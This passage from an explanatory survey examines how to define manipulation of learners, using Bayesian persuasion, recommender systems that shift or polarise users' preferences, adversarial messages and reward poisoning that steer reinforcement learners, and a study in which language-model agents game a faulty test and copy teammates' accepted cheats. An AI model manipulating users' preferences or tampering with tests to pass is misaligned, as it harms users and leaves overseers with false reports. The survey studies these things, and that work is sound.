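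The choice of standard hardly matters in the case of the student and the rocks. The figure of 0.64 was wrong, the rival knew it, and the student would have agreed if he had seen all the rocks. The standards lead to different conclusions mainly in cases about values and emotions, where there is often no agreed correct answer.

### A judge who reasons perfectly

A shaper can also steer a learner's beliefs without causing any error in reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants to get each verdict right and convicts if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge would acquit them all.

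The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example by deciding which forensic tests to order, and must report the result whatever it is. The judge knows how often the chosen investigation incriminates guilty defendants and how often it incriminates innocent ones. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones.

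Out of 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 3/7 × 70 = 30 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, he calculates the probability of guilt by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5

This is just enough to convict.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
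|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though he knows that only 30 percent are guilty. He isn't being foolish, because although he knows that half the people he convicts are innocent, he can't tell which ones.

No other investigation would lead him to convict more defendants. Because he updates correctly, the probability he assigns to guilt has to average 0.3 across all the defendants. If he convicts a share c of them, and assigns guilt a probability of at least 0.5 each time, the average is at least 0.5c. So 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, and c can't exceed 0.6.

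The prosecutor influences the judge's beliefs but not his payoffs, so this is manipulation under the learning-process criterion. It is not manipulation under most of the other accounts. The judge deliberates, knows how the prosecutor is influencing him, receives only evidence, and believes what the evidence supports. The prosecutor also gains no more than her commitment value, since she in effect announces a fixed strategy and the judge gives his best reply. Gorin's account is an exception and does count this as manipulation, because the prosecutor cares about the evidence only as a way to get convictions. Renzo's account could support either verdict, because a judge who convicts an innocent person has a reason to do so given the evidence but not given the facts.

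It seems more accurate to say that the prosecutor wronged 30 innocent people than that she manipulated the judge. He could fairly complain that she could have run the accurate investigation instead, and that hers led him to no more correct verdicts than he would have reached without it. But his objection is to her choice of what evidence to gather, and he reasoned as well as anyone could have with the evidence he had.

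The limit of 60 percent depends on the judge knowing how the investigation works. If he wrongly believed that it was perfectly accurate, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminated everybody, and the judge would convict all 100 defendants (at least until he became suspicious). The probability he assigned to guilt would then average 1 instead of 0.3.

### Sound habits and selected experience

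Most learners know much less than the judge about where their evidence comes from. Gorin cites an example from the philosopher Carol Rovane. You are about to leave the house without an umbrella. I know that you always take yours when your housemates have taken theirs, so I remove every umbrella but yours from the stand to amuse myself. You see the nearly empty stand, conclude that the others expect rain, and take your umbrella. Copying housemates who may have seen the forecast is a good habit, and I used it to mislead you.

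The same thing can happen over a series of choices. Suppose a new restaurant serves a good meal on 60 percent of evenings, and a diner's usual place does so on 50 percent. He tries the new one once and goes back only if the meal is good. With plenty of other restaurants nearby, this is a sensible rule. But 40 percent of diners who follow it will have a bad first meal and never discover that the new restaurant is better. Their mistake lasts because they don't return for the meals that would correct it. Someone whose first meal was unusually good goes back and soon learns how good the restaurant usually is.

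Chance alone produces this error, so it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the diner. Suppose the owner of the usual place knows that every meal at his rival's new restaurant is bad on Tuesdays, when its best cook is off. He recommends the restaurant to his customers and suggests they go on a Tuesday. They all have a bad meal, and none of them goes back. The owner has chosen his customers' experience so that a sensible habit leads them to the wrong conclusion, without lying or changing the food at either restaurant. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained did something similar when it put the other option's rewards where people were unlikely to find them.

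The prosecutor and the restaurant owner both selected evidence to suit themselves. The judge could allow for this because he knew how the prosecutor had selected it. To make the same allowance, the diners would have needed to know about the cook.

This suggests two ways of respecting a learner's reasons. A shaper could provide representative evidence, for instance by recommending an evening picked at random, or it could select evidence freely, provided its influence would survive if the learner found out how and why it made the selection. The first is stricter than necessary. The honest geologist's rocks at 0.29 and 0.31 weren't a typical sample, but they taught her student far more than two random rocks would have.

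### The disclosure test

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) applies an idea of this kind to arguments between people. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion, and Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks they shouldn't make him wary, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her position.

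Breakey calls this rational manipulation and says it fails a "sunlight test", because it wouldn't work if Bob understood what Anna was doing. But Anna hasn't manipulated Bob if she ran out of time and chose to cover the points she considered most important, or if Bob has a compelling reason to expect one-sided arguments, as people do with salespeople. When courts keep some kinds of evidence from jurors, they tell the jurors about the restriction.

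We can apply the same test to learning by asking whether the influence would still work if the shaper explained what it was doing and why:

| Influence | What the shaper would have to explain | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The geologist's rocks at 0.29 and 0.31 | She picked one from each side of the cut-off | Yes |
| The rival's rocks at 0.29 and 0.99 | She left out a good rock at 0.31 | No |
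| A rhyme about the days in each month | Rhymes are easy to remember | Yes |
| The prosecutor's investigation | It incriminates 3/7 of innocent people | Yes, because the judge already knew |
| The suggestion to go on a Tuesday | The best cook is off that day | No |
| The profit-seeking trustee's early repayments | It will repay nothing in the last round | Mostly not |

Under this test, neither the rhyme nor the teacher who owned only the rocks at 0.01 and 0.59 counts as manipulation, though the earlier proposal about peculiarities of an update rule wrongly counted both. If this teacher told her student that she was using those rocks because their midpoint is the true cut-off, he would still learn that the cut-off is 0.30, and he would have a better reason to believe it.

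It also explains why true statements can mislead. Gorin describes a medical researcher who tells terminally ill patients that a new drug has serious side effects but extends life twice as long as their current drug. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one. Many patients would prefer one comfortable month to two miserable ones. If he told them why he had said "twice as long", they would ask how long that was, and some would refuse the drug.

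### Open pressure and harmless surprises

Some influence still works after it is disclosed, yet seems manipulative. The colleague who encouraged the relapse had already disclosed everything, and Megan had in effect done the same when she flirted in front of Darcy. Extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma also works when disclosed, because the other player's best reply to an announced extortionate policy is still to cooperate.

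Under a stricter version of the test, an influence would be manipulative if the target, knowing everything, would not regard it as giving them a *reason* to respond as they did. Darcy would say Megan's flirting gave him no reason to be jealous, since he knew she didn't mean it. The recovering alcoholic wouldn't think her rival's description of drunkenness was a good reason to drink. Both cases would therefore count as manipulation. The rhyme still would not, because the student thinks he has good reason to trust the teacher who taught it to him.

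Like the learning-process criterion, though, the view that manipulation bypasses rational agency does not cover pressure that works by making refusal actually worse for the target. Tonya could say that Irving's sulking gave her a reason to give in, and the player facing extortion has a reason to cooperate.

Surprises create the opposite problem. Suppose your friends invite you to a quiet dinner and hide 20 people in the back room. They deliberately and secretly give you a false belief, and the plan would fail if they told you about it. The learning-process criterion, the covert view, the disclosure test and most trickery accounts all count this as manipulation. One response is to accept that it is harmless manipulation. The encyclopedia similarly suggests that it may not be wrong at all to use misdirection in a game or to work on an audience's emotions in a play.

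Another response is to ask instead whether the target would object on finding out. Most people don't mind having been tricked into attending their own surprise party, but the Tuesday diners and the rival's student would have good grounds for complaint. This test explains why audiences at a magic show aren't victims, and it fits Breakey's principle that we should influence others only with their consent, or in ways we expect they would consent to.

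But influence sometimes causes people to approve of it. After the dean's psychologists intervene, Beth values hard work above almost everything else, and she might well be grateful if she learned what they had done. Her approval would come from the values they had given her, so it tells us little about whether they respected her reasons. To use consent as a test here, we would have to ask what Beth wanted before the intervention, or what she would have come to want without it.

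## Whether manipulation is preference change that would not otherwise have happened

A counterfactual definition of manipulation compares what Beth wants after the psychologists' intervention with what she would have wanted without it, regardless of whether she approves of her new values. In its simplest form, it counts any difference as manipulation.

The definition covers only changes to a learner's preferences, which are one of the learning-process criterion's three targets. In practice the distinction is unclear, because researchers often use "preferences" to include beliefs and moods, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out.

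Most of the formal work on this idea concerns recommender systems, programs that choose which posts, videos or songs to show someone next. A recommender can get more clicks by learning what its users like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. The number of clicks doesn't show which has happened.

### How a recommender gains from changing its users

Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyse such cases in *Agent Incentives* (2021) using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects and special symbols for the agent's decisions and rewards. In their example, a recommender decides which posts to show and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions.

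An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could gain by using its decision to influence that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The path from posts through opinions to clicks meets this condition, so the recommender may gain by changing opinions.

Suppose a calm reader clicks on an ordinary news post 30 percent of the time, and an angry reader does so 60 percent of the time. A post written to enrage people gets a click only 20 percent of the time, but it makes a calm reader angry. Starting with a calm reader, the recommender shows two posts:

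| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if the reader stayed calm |
|---|---|---|
| News, then news | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Enraging, then news | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

The enraging post is worth showing only because it changes the reader's mood. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the original reader predicts, as in the right-hand column. The recommender then has no incentive to make anyone angry, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts the reader would like.

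A recommender with an incentive to change users won't necessarily act on it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) therefore also defines when a recommender exploits its influence. It does so if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

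Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a simulated recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, had a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on either of the others. Studies have found that seeing a lot of content from the other side can polarise people, so they programmed partisan users to favour their own side more after seeing posts from the opposing one.

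The recommender, a Q-learner, learned to exploit this. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side a user favored. In the second quarter it mostly recommended the opposing side, although this earned few clicks at the time. In the second half it recommended the user's own side to the user, who had by then become more partisan. With centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift, it recommended what they already liked.

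A much simpler program did about as well by recommending at random for ten rounds and then keeping to whichever source had the best record so far. The recommender therefore didn't need to polarise anyone to do well, yet it learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it. The polarising effect was built into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how strong such an effect is in real users.

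### Predicting how users would have changed anyway

Rewarding a recommender according to a model of the original user creates a problem when the user changes for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics in this way. A recommender that relied on the old model would go on showing them very little political content. To avoid this, its designers need to predict how users would have changed without it.

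Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call these changes natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would be the changes a user would go through with access to all available content and full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can observe those changes, so the researchers approximate them with a recommender that chooses content at random.

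Their method trains a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender. It then scores the items those users would choose against three sets of preferences: those they would have by then, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. A large gap between the first score and the other two is a warning sign. Designers can also train a recommender to maximise the sum of all three scores, which penalises it for changing users' preferences in ways that would not otherwise have happened.

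The researchers tested this on simulated users, who chose more predictably when they had certain preferences. This gave a recommender a reason to push them towards those preferences. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
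| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it might matter to a company that earns its money from engagement. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the model learned from past clicks instead of on the simulated users themselves, raising the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52.

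### Leaving delicate states alone

Another approach tries to remove a system's reason for changing people, without deciding which changes are acceptable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's surroundings "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want from it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be one example. The agents they propose still maximise reward, but count only the effects of their actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

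In their illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues' agent evaluates its options as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it sees no gain in pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it ignores only what it could gain by pushing them in and has no goal of keeping people out of the river.

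The authors also tried the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

A recommender trained this way can therefore pass a test of intent and still fail the counterfactual test. It has no incentive to change its users' preferences, but they end up with preferences they would not otherwise have had. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They add that stability is hard to prove.

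### The choice of baseline

All these methods need a baseline, which is what would have happened without the influence. Suppose a listener's taste for jazz, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.2. Over the next year it would have drifted to 0.3 without any music app, because a friend of hers has joined a band. With a rival app it would have reached 0.65, and with the app she actually uses it reaches 0.7.

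| Baseline | Her taste in the baseline | Change due to the app |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| No app | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The rival app | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The starting point is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it attributes to the app changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues, discussing harm as one of four features of manipulation, object that people change without being manipulated and that many changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. This baseline also misses influence that *prevents* change. If the app had kept the listener's taste at 0.2, the measured change would be zero, although her taste would have reached 0.3 without the app.

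Preventing a change in preferences can also matter a lot. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a man, Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot's training rewards it only for what Charlie approved of at the start, it may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

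The 2024 paper uses inaction as its baseline. In its definition, a system influences a person's preferences if they are likely to develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | do nothing)

Here π is the system's policy, and each θ is the person's state of mind at one moment. The formula compares whole sequences of these states, so it also detects influence that leads someone to the same final preference through different intermediate states.

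For a music app, doing nothing could mean playing nothing, playing songs at random, or not existing. Random songs might expose the listener to far more jazz than she would hear without an app. What would have happened otherwise also depends on how everyone else responds. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, show that the effect of changing a game depends on which agents know about the change before they choose their policies. If the app disappeared, the listener might end up at 0.3 if nobody adjusted, but at 0.65 if she looked for a replacement and other companies competed for her.

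The rival app is in some ways the most realistic baseline, since most people who left one music app would use another. But suppose both apps use the same trick and either would take her to 0.7. The change relative to the baseline is then zero whichever app she uses, so neither company counts as having manipulated her. Philosophers of causation call this problem preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced.

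An experiment can set the baseline in advance by using a control group. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated their options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to either a neutral AI assistant or one of two manipulative ones. In the financial decisions, the groups' initial ratings did not differ significantly. Across both kinds of decision, the type of assistant accounted for between 5 and 16 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the option. This is good evidence of an average effect compared with a neutral assistant, but it can't show what any one participant would have preferred, or what people would have chosen without an assistant.

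### Why the size of a change is not enough

Suppose we agree to use the baseline without an app, so that the listener's taste has changed by 0.4. The app could have caused this by offering a series of programmes on how jazz musicians improvise, which taught her to hear things she used to miss. Or it could have detected when she was in a good mood and played jazz only then, so that she came to associate the two. The second method seems much more manipulative, but the change is 0.4 either way.

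A threshold for the size of the preference change wouldn't help. An accurate documentary about farming could turn someone who loves meat into a vegetarian in one evening, while an advertisement that pairs a brand of beer with beautiful scenery might barely affect anyone's taste. The documentary causes the larger change but is the better candidate for rational persuasion.

A richer mathematical description has the same difficulty. Ordinary decision problems use one reward function, a rule that scores every outcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the reward function change as the person changes. In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy videos to a man named Bob. He scores the first video at −100, but watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores later ones at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him three videos is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A recommender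 that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him.

This looks like manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. Suppose Bob hates his first piano lesson, but it makes him love playing, so he scores every later lesson at +100. Most people would be glad that someone got him to go.

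The obvious next step is to evaluate the change by Bob's own preferences, but those preferences are what changed. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives that a system could pursue on behalf of someone whose preferences change. Five of them show how much depends on which preferences count:

| Preferences used to judge the outcome | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Converting Bob pays off from the third video |
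| Those the person has at the end | Converting Bob pays off from the first video |
| Those the person had at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| All of these, and any others the person could come to have | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

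Using the initial preferences does not guarantee that they will last. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but once he does, he finds that he dislikes it.

### Whether the person would accept the change

Neither the size of a preference change nor its formal structure is enough to identify manipulation, so we could add the earlier test of whether the person would object if they learned how the change came about. The jazz listener might be pleased to learn that a series of programmes had taught her to hear improvisation, but annoyed to learn that the app had been tracking her moods.

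Ashton and Franklin defend a version of this for recommender systems. They argue that no causal analysis can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without information about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that avoided changing his tastes would leave him with a dislike he wants to lose. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may welcome a change that comes from their own learning but reject the same change if someone else schemed to cause it.

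Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that recommenders should ask users for consent before showing them material that is likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. A recommender would then have to predict its effects on each user, which would be difficult even for a well-designed system.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test in 1991 that looks backwards instead. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist how it was developing when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their ability to reflect on this must also be unimpaired, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The listener's taste passes if she would have let the programmes go on teaching her about jazz, and fails if she would have turned off the app once she noticed what it was doing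 with her moods.

Alfred Mele's story about Ann and Beth supports the idea that history matters. Ann came to value hard work through her own choices. Psychologists then use her as a model to change the values of her colleague Beth, so that the two women have the same values and would give the same answers to questions about them. Mele argues that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not. If he is right, examining what a person wants now can't establish whether someone manipulated them. Mele attributes the difference to the process that changed Beth, which bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and gave her values she can't easily shed. He makes an exception for people who arrange the process themselves, so someone who pays a hypnotist to rid them of a craving may still be autonomous.

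Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, sets aside history and uses a different counterfactual. He argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we usually apply to people. In his account, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, when they have the relevant information and enough time to think).

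Tarsney's account is about choices, but we can apply the same idea to the listener's taste. Suppose that after hearing plenty of jazz and learning how the app works, she would settle on 0.6. The app moved her from 0.2 to 0.7, which reduced her distance from this considered taste from 0.4 to 0.1. If she would settle on 0.25 instead, the app increased that distance from 0.05 to 0.45, which counts against it. We no longer need to know what she would have done with a rival app or with none.

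However, this standard ignores how the influence works. If a chatbot lies to someone and the lie leads them to the choice they would have endorsed anyway, the lie isn't manipulative on Tarsney's account. Definitions based on harm have the same difficulty with manipulation for someone's own good. Christman's and Mele's accounts can handle such cases better because they depend on how the change came about.

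### When the influence also produces the endorsement

Endorsement is hard to rely on because the influence may have produced it, as with Beth. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She would approve of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her at the start.

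Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this problem. If a recommender needs users' consent to change their preferences, it could first change their meta-preferences and then obtain consent. They note that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how much harder it would be for a recommender to shift them.

We could ask Alice as she was before she was influenced. This gives the right answer in her case but the wrong one in many others. A teenager who finds novels boring might refuse to let a teacher make him enjoy them, yet be grateful ten years later if the teacher did so anyway. People who already hold harmful views, like the Bob who starts out as a conspiracy theorist, could also veto any influence that might lead them to give up those views.

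Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later person protects Alice, but it also rules out the teacher. Carroll, Foote and colleagues' strictest objective goes further, allowing a policy only if, in every state of mind they could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Only inaction passes in Bob's case and in the case of the piano lessons, since the two have the same mathematics.

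Christman's conditions offer a solution, because they discount approval that depends on impaired reflection. Perhaps the assistant impaired Alice's reflection by soothing worries that she had good reason to take seriously, whereas the teacher gave his pupil a better understanding of novels. This fits most people's judgements about the two cases. But it requires distinguishing influences that improve a person's reflection from those that damage it, which definitions based on rational agency try to do. Once we add endorsement, the comparison with what would otherwise have happened does little to determine which influences count as manipulation.

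### Exploited learners whose preferences never change

The counterfactual definition also misses a kind of influence that the learning-process criterion was meant to cover. In the diagrams that Mishra and colleagues use for games, an agent's decision rule is separate from the numbers that determine its payoffs. A shaper that exploits a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma changes the learner's decision rule but not those numbers.

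If those payoffs represent the learner's preferences, the preferences are the same as they were at the start, and the same as they would have been after training without a shaper or against a rival shaper. By this definition, the learner is not manipulated even when it ends up worse off, as it did against M-FOS. The people in the bandit experiments were not manipulated by this definition either. The adversary steered their choices, but they presumably wanted the one-cent rewards as much at the end as at the beginning.

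A defender of the definition could reply that we should infer preferences from choices, as economists often do. The learner's shift towards cooperation would then count as a change of preference. But so would the café customer's decision to come on Mondays when the coffee costs $3, and the definition would no longer distinguish influencing preferences from offering an ordinary discount.

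## What the tests mean when the learner is an artificial system

Most definitions of manipulation refer to the target's beliefs, preferences or reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether programs have any of these. The verb "manipulate" doesn't settle the question, because people also use it for objects that clearly have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot manipulating a plane's controls, which implies no wrongdoing. Someone who thinks programs can be manipulated only in this sense could accept all the results about M-FOS and describe them as one piece of software operating another.

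### Weights, memory and context

A program can learn in several ways. Training changes a neural network's parameters, also called its weights. Many language-model agents also have a memory, such as a file of notes that they can read in later conversations. Within a conversation, a model learns in context, much as the agents that extorted each other did within a single game. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time.

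| Where the program learns | What could count as a belief | What could count as a preference | How long an influence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A prediction or an estimate of value | An outcome it reliably acts to bring about | Until further training changes it |
| Memory | A note that it relies on | A recorded wish or instruction | Until someone edits the file |
| Context window | A conclusion it draws from the text so far | A goal it takes from the prompt | Usually until the conversation ends |

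A functional substitute for belief counts a state as a belief because of what it does. A Q-learner's estimate rises after a reward and then affects what the program chooses, so it works somewhat like a belief. Preferences are harder to define this way, because the reward used in training can differ from the outcome the trained program pursues, as it did for the CoinRun program that ran past the coin. A functional version of rational agency could be the capacity to do better at one's objective when given relevant evidence. A Q-learner has a little of this capacity, and a language model that changes its plan after someone points out a mistake has more.

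### Messages that carry no information

In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs (*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, 2026). *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested how far such messages alone could influence a learner.

The learners were small neural networks practising simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or reaching for a target with a robot arm. At every step, an adversary appended some numbers to what the learner observed. It couldn't hide anything, change the rewards or the task, or see what the learner did. The numbers had to be a fixed function of the situation, which the learner could already see in full, so they gave it no new information. This setup isolates influence on learning much better than the prisoner's dilemma and bandit experiments did,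 because the shaper in those experiments always affected the learner's payoffs.

A small example shows how such messages can matter. Suppose a program should respond with 1 in situation A and −1 in situation B. It stores a number for each situation and a weight w that both situations share. Its response is the number for the current situation plus w times the message. The stored numbers and w start at 0. The program practises once in A, where its response is 1 too low. To correct this, it adds 0.25 to its number for A and 0.25 times the message to w.

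| Message in A | Message in B | New response in A (should be 1) | New response in B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Practising in A makes the program worse in B if the message is 1 in both situations, but better in both if the message in B is −1. Lu and colleagues found signs of both effects in the pole task. With the adversary's messages, what the network learned from the start of an attempt interfered with what it learned from the end. With messages from an ally they had trained to help the learner, the two reinforced each other.

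They also proved that the messages cannot affect a learner that keeps a separate entry for every combination of situation and message, provided it initially treats all messages alike. Such a learner never applies what it learns in one situation to another. A learner that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually will still do so, but the messages may slow it down considerably.

The researchers adjusted the adversary only after complete training runs, so it learned from its long-term effects. For the pole task, this meant training more than 8 million learners, which took two hours. Learners trained with the finished adversary did far worse than those given random numbers or zeros, and those trained with the ally improved faster. Another kind of adversary could adapt while the learner trained, but did not account for how the learner would develop. The learner eventually learned to ignore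 its messages.

In a further experiment, messages sent during training let the adversary control the learner afterwards. The robot arm had learned to reach for a blue circle, but new messages made it reach for a yellow one. The adversary did this almost as well as a program that moved the arm directly.

Both the adversary and the ally are manipulative under the learning-process criterion. They are also manipulative under the view that manipulation bypasses rational agency, if applied literally, because neither gives the learner any evidence. Under the counterfactual definition, neither is manipulative if the learner's preferences are its reward function, which never changed. If its preferences are instead the outcomes it pursues, the robot arm's preferences may have changed.

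These were small networks that received the adversary's numbers throughout their training, so the results don't show that anyone could steer a large model this way. A later paper, *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), studies messages that do carry information. The sender knows the facts, and the receiver learns from experience how to respond to each message. The judge in the earlier example had to know how the prosecutor's investigation worked, but this receiver doesn't know how the sender selects messages. In this model, cheap talk and the prosecutor's kind of persuasion are equivalent.

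### False feedback

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) summarises research since 2018 showing that an adversary can steer standard bandit algorithms toward an option of its choice by altering the rewards they observe. The total change required grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average change per round shrinks toward zero. In 2019, Liu and Shroff showed that the adversary does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

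An attacker can also mislead such learners by altering the descriptions of their options. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, changed these descriptions slightly and left the rewards alone. Their method caused losses up to 2.8 times as large as those from earlier attacks. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers false rewards for learners that adapt within a context window, so fixed weights alone do not protect a learner.

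Some learners and problems are much harder to exploit than others. For one class of problems, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) derives a condition that determines whether small alterations to the rewards can redirect a learner. In a simulation in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), false rewards in 1,200 of 40,000 rounds left an ordinary learner with a regret of 0.62 percent and a robust one with 0.42 percent. But as *Beyond Reward Suppression* points out, research on robust learners typically assumes a weaker adversary, one that must alter the feedback before seeing the learner's choice.

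What makes feedback false is less obvious for a program than for a person. Someone who receives a cent in a bandit task has a cent, whatever the experimenter's motives. If a program's only goal is to increase the number it receives, an adversary that raises the number has made the option more rewarding, which is an ordinary incentive. But researchers say that the adversary misleads the learner, because they compare the number with a true reward, such as whether a customer really liked a film. This comparison assumes that the program has a purpose beyond the number, and that purpose usually comes from the people who use it.

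### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also influence each other's learning unintentionally. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems in which one of the tests for checking solutions was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

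Only 7 percent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated when working alone. In teams, these agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, which marked those that passed the visible tests as accepted and all others as rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. Accepted cheats also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test every time.

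Nobody planted a cheat in this experiment. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying: an accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show other agents how to pass. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, which supports the first explanation. Most agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which supports the second. Both explanations are probably partly right. A chat message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference.

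Vaid also looked for a sign of permission inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe, a simple detector for patterns in a network's internal activity. The probe's scale ran from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was allowed. An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. Such a measurement could stand in for evidence about a program's beliefs, but it doesn't establish that the detected activity causes the cheating.

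The influence was much weaker when it could be passed on only through written notes. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The models' weights never changed, and Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if accepted cheats became part of a model's training data.

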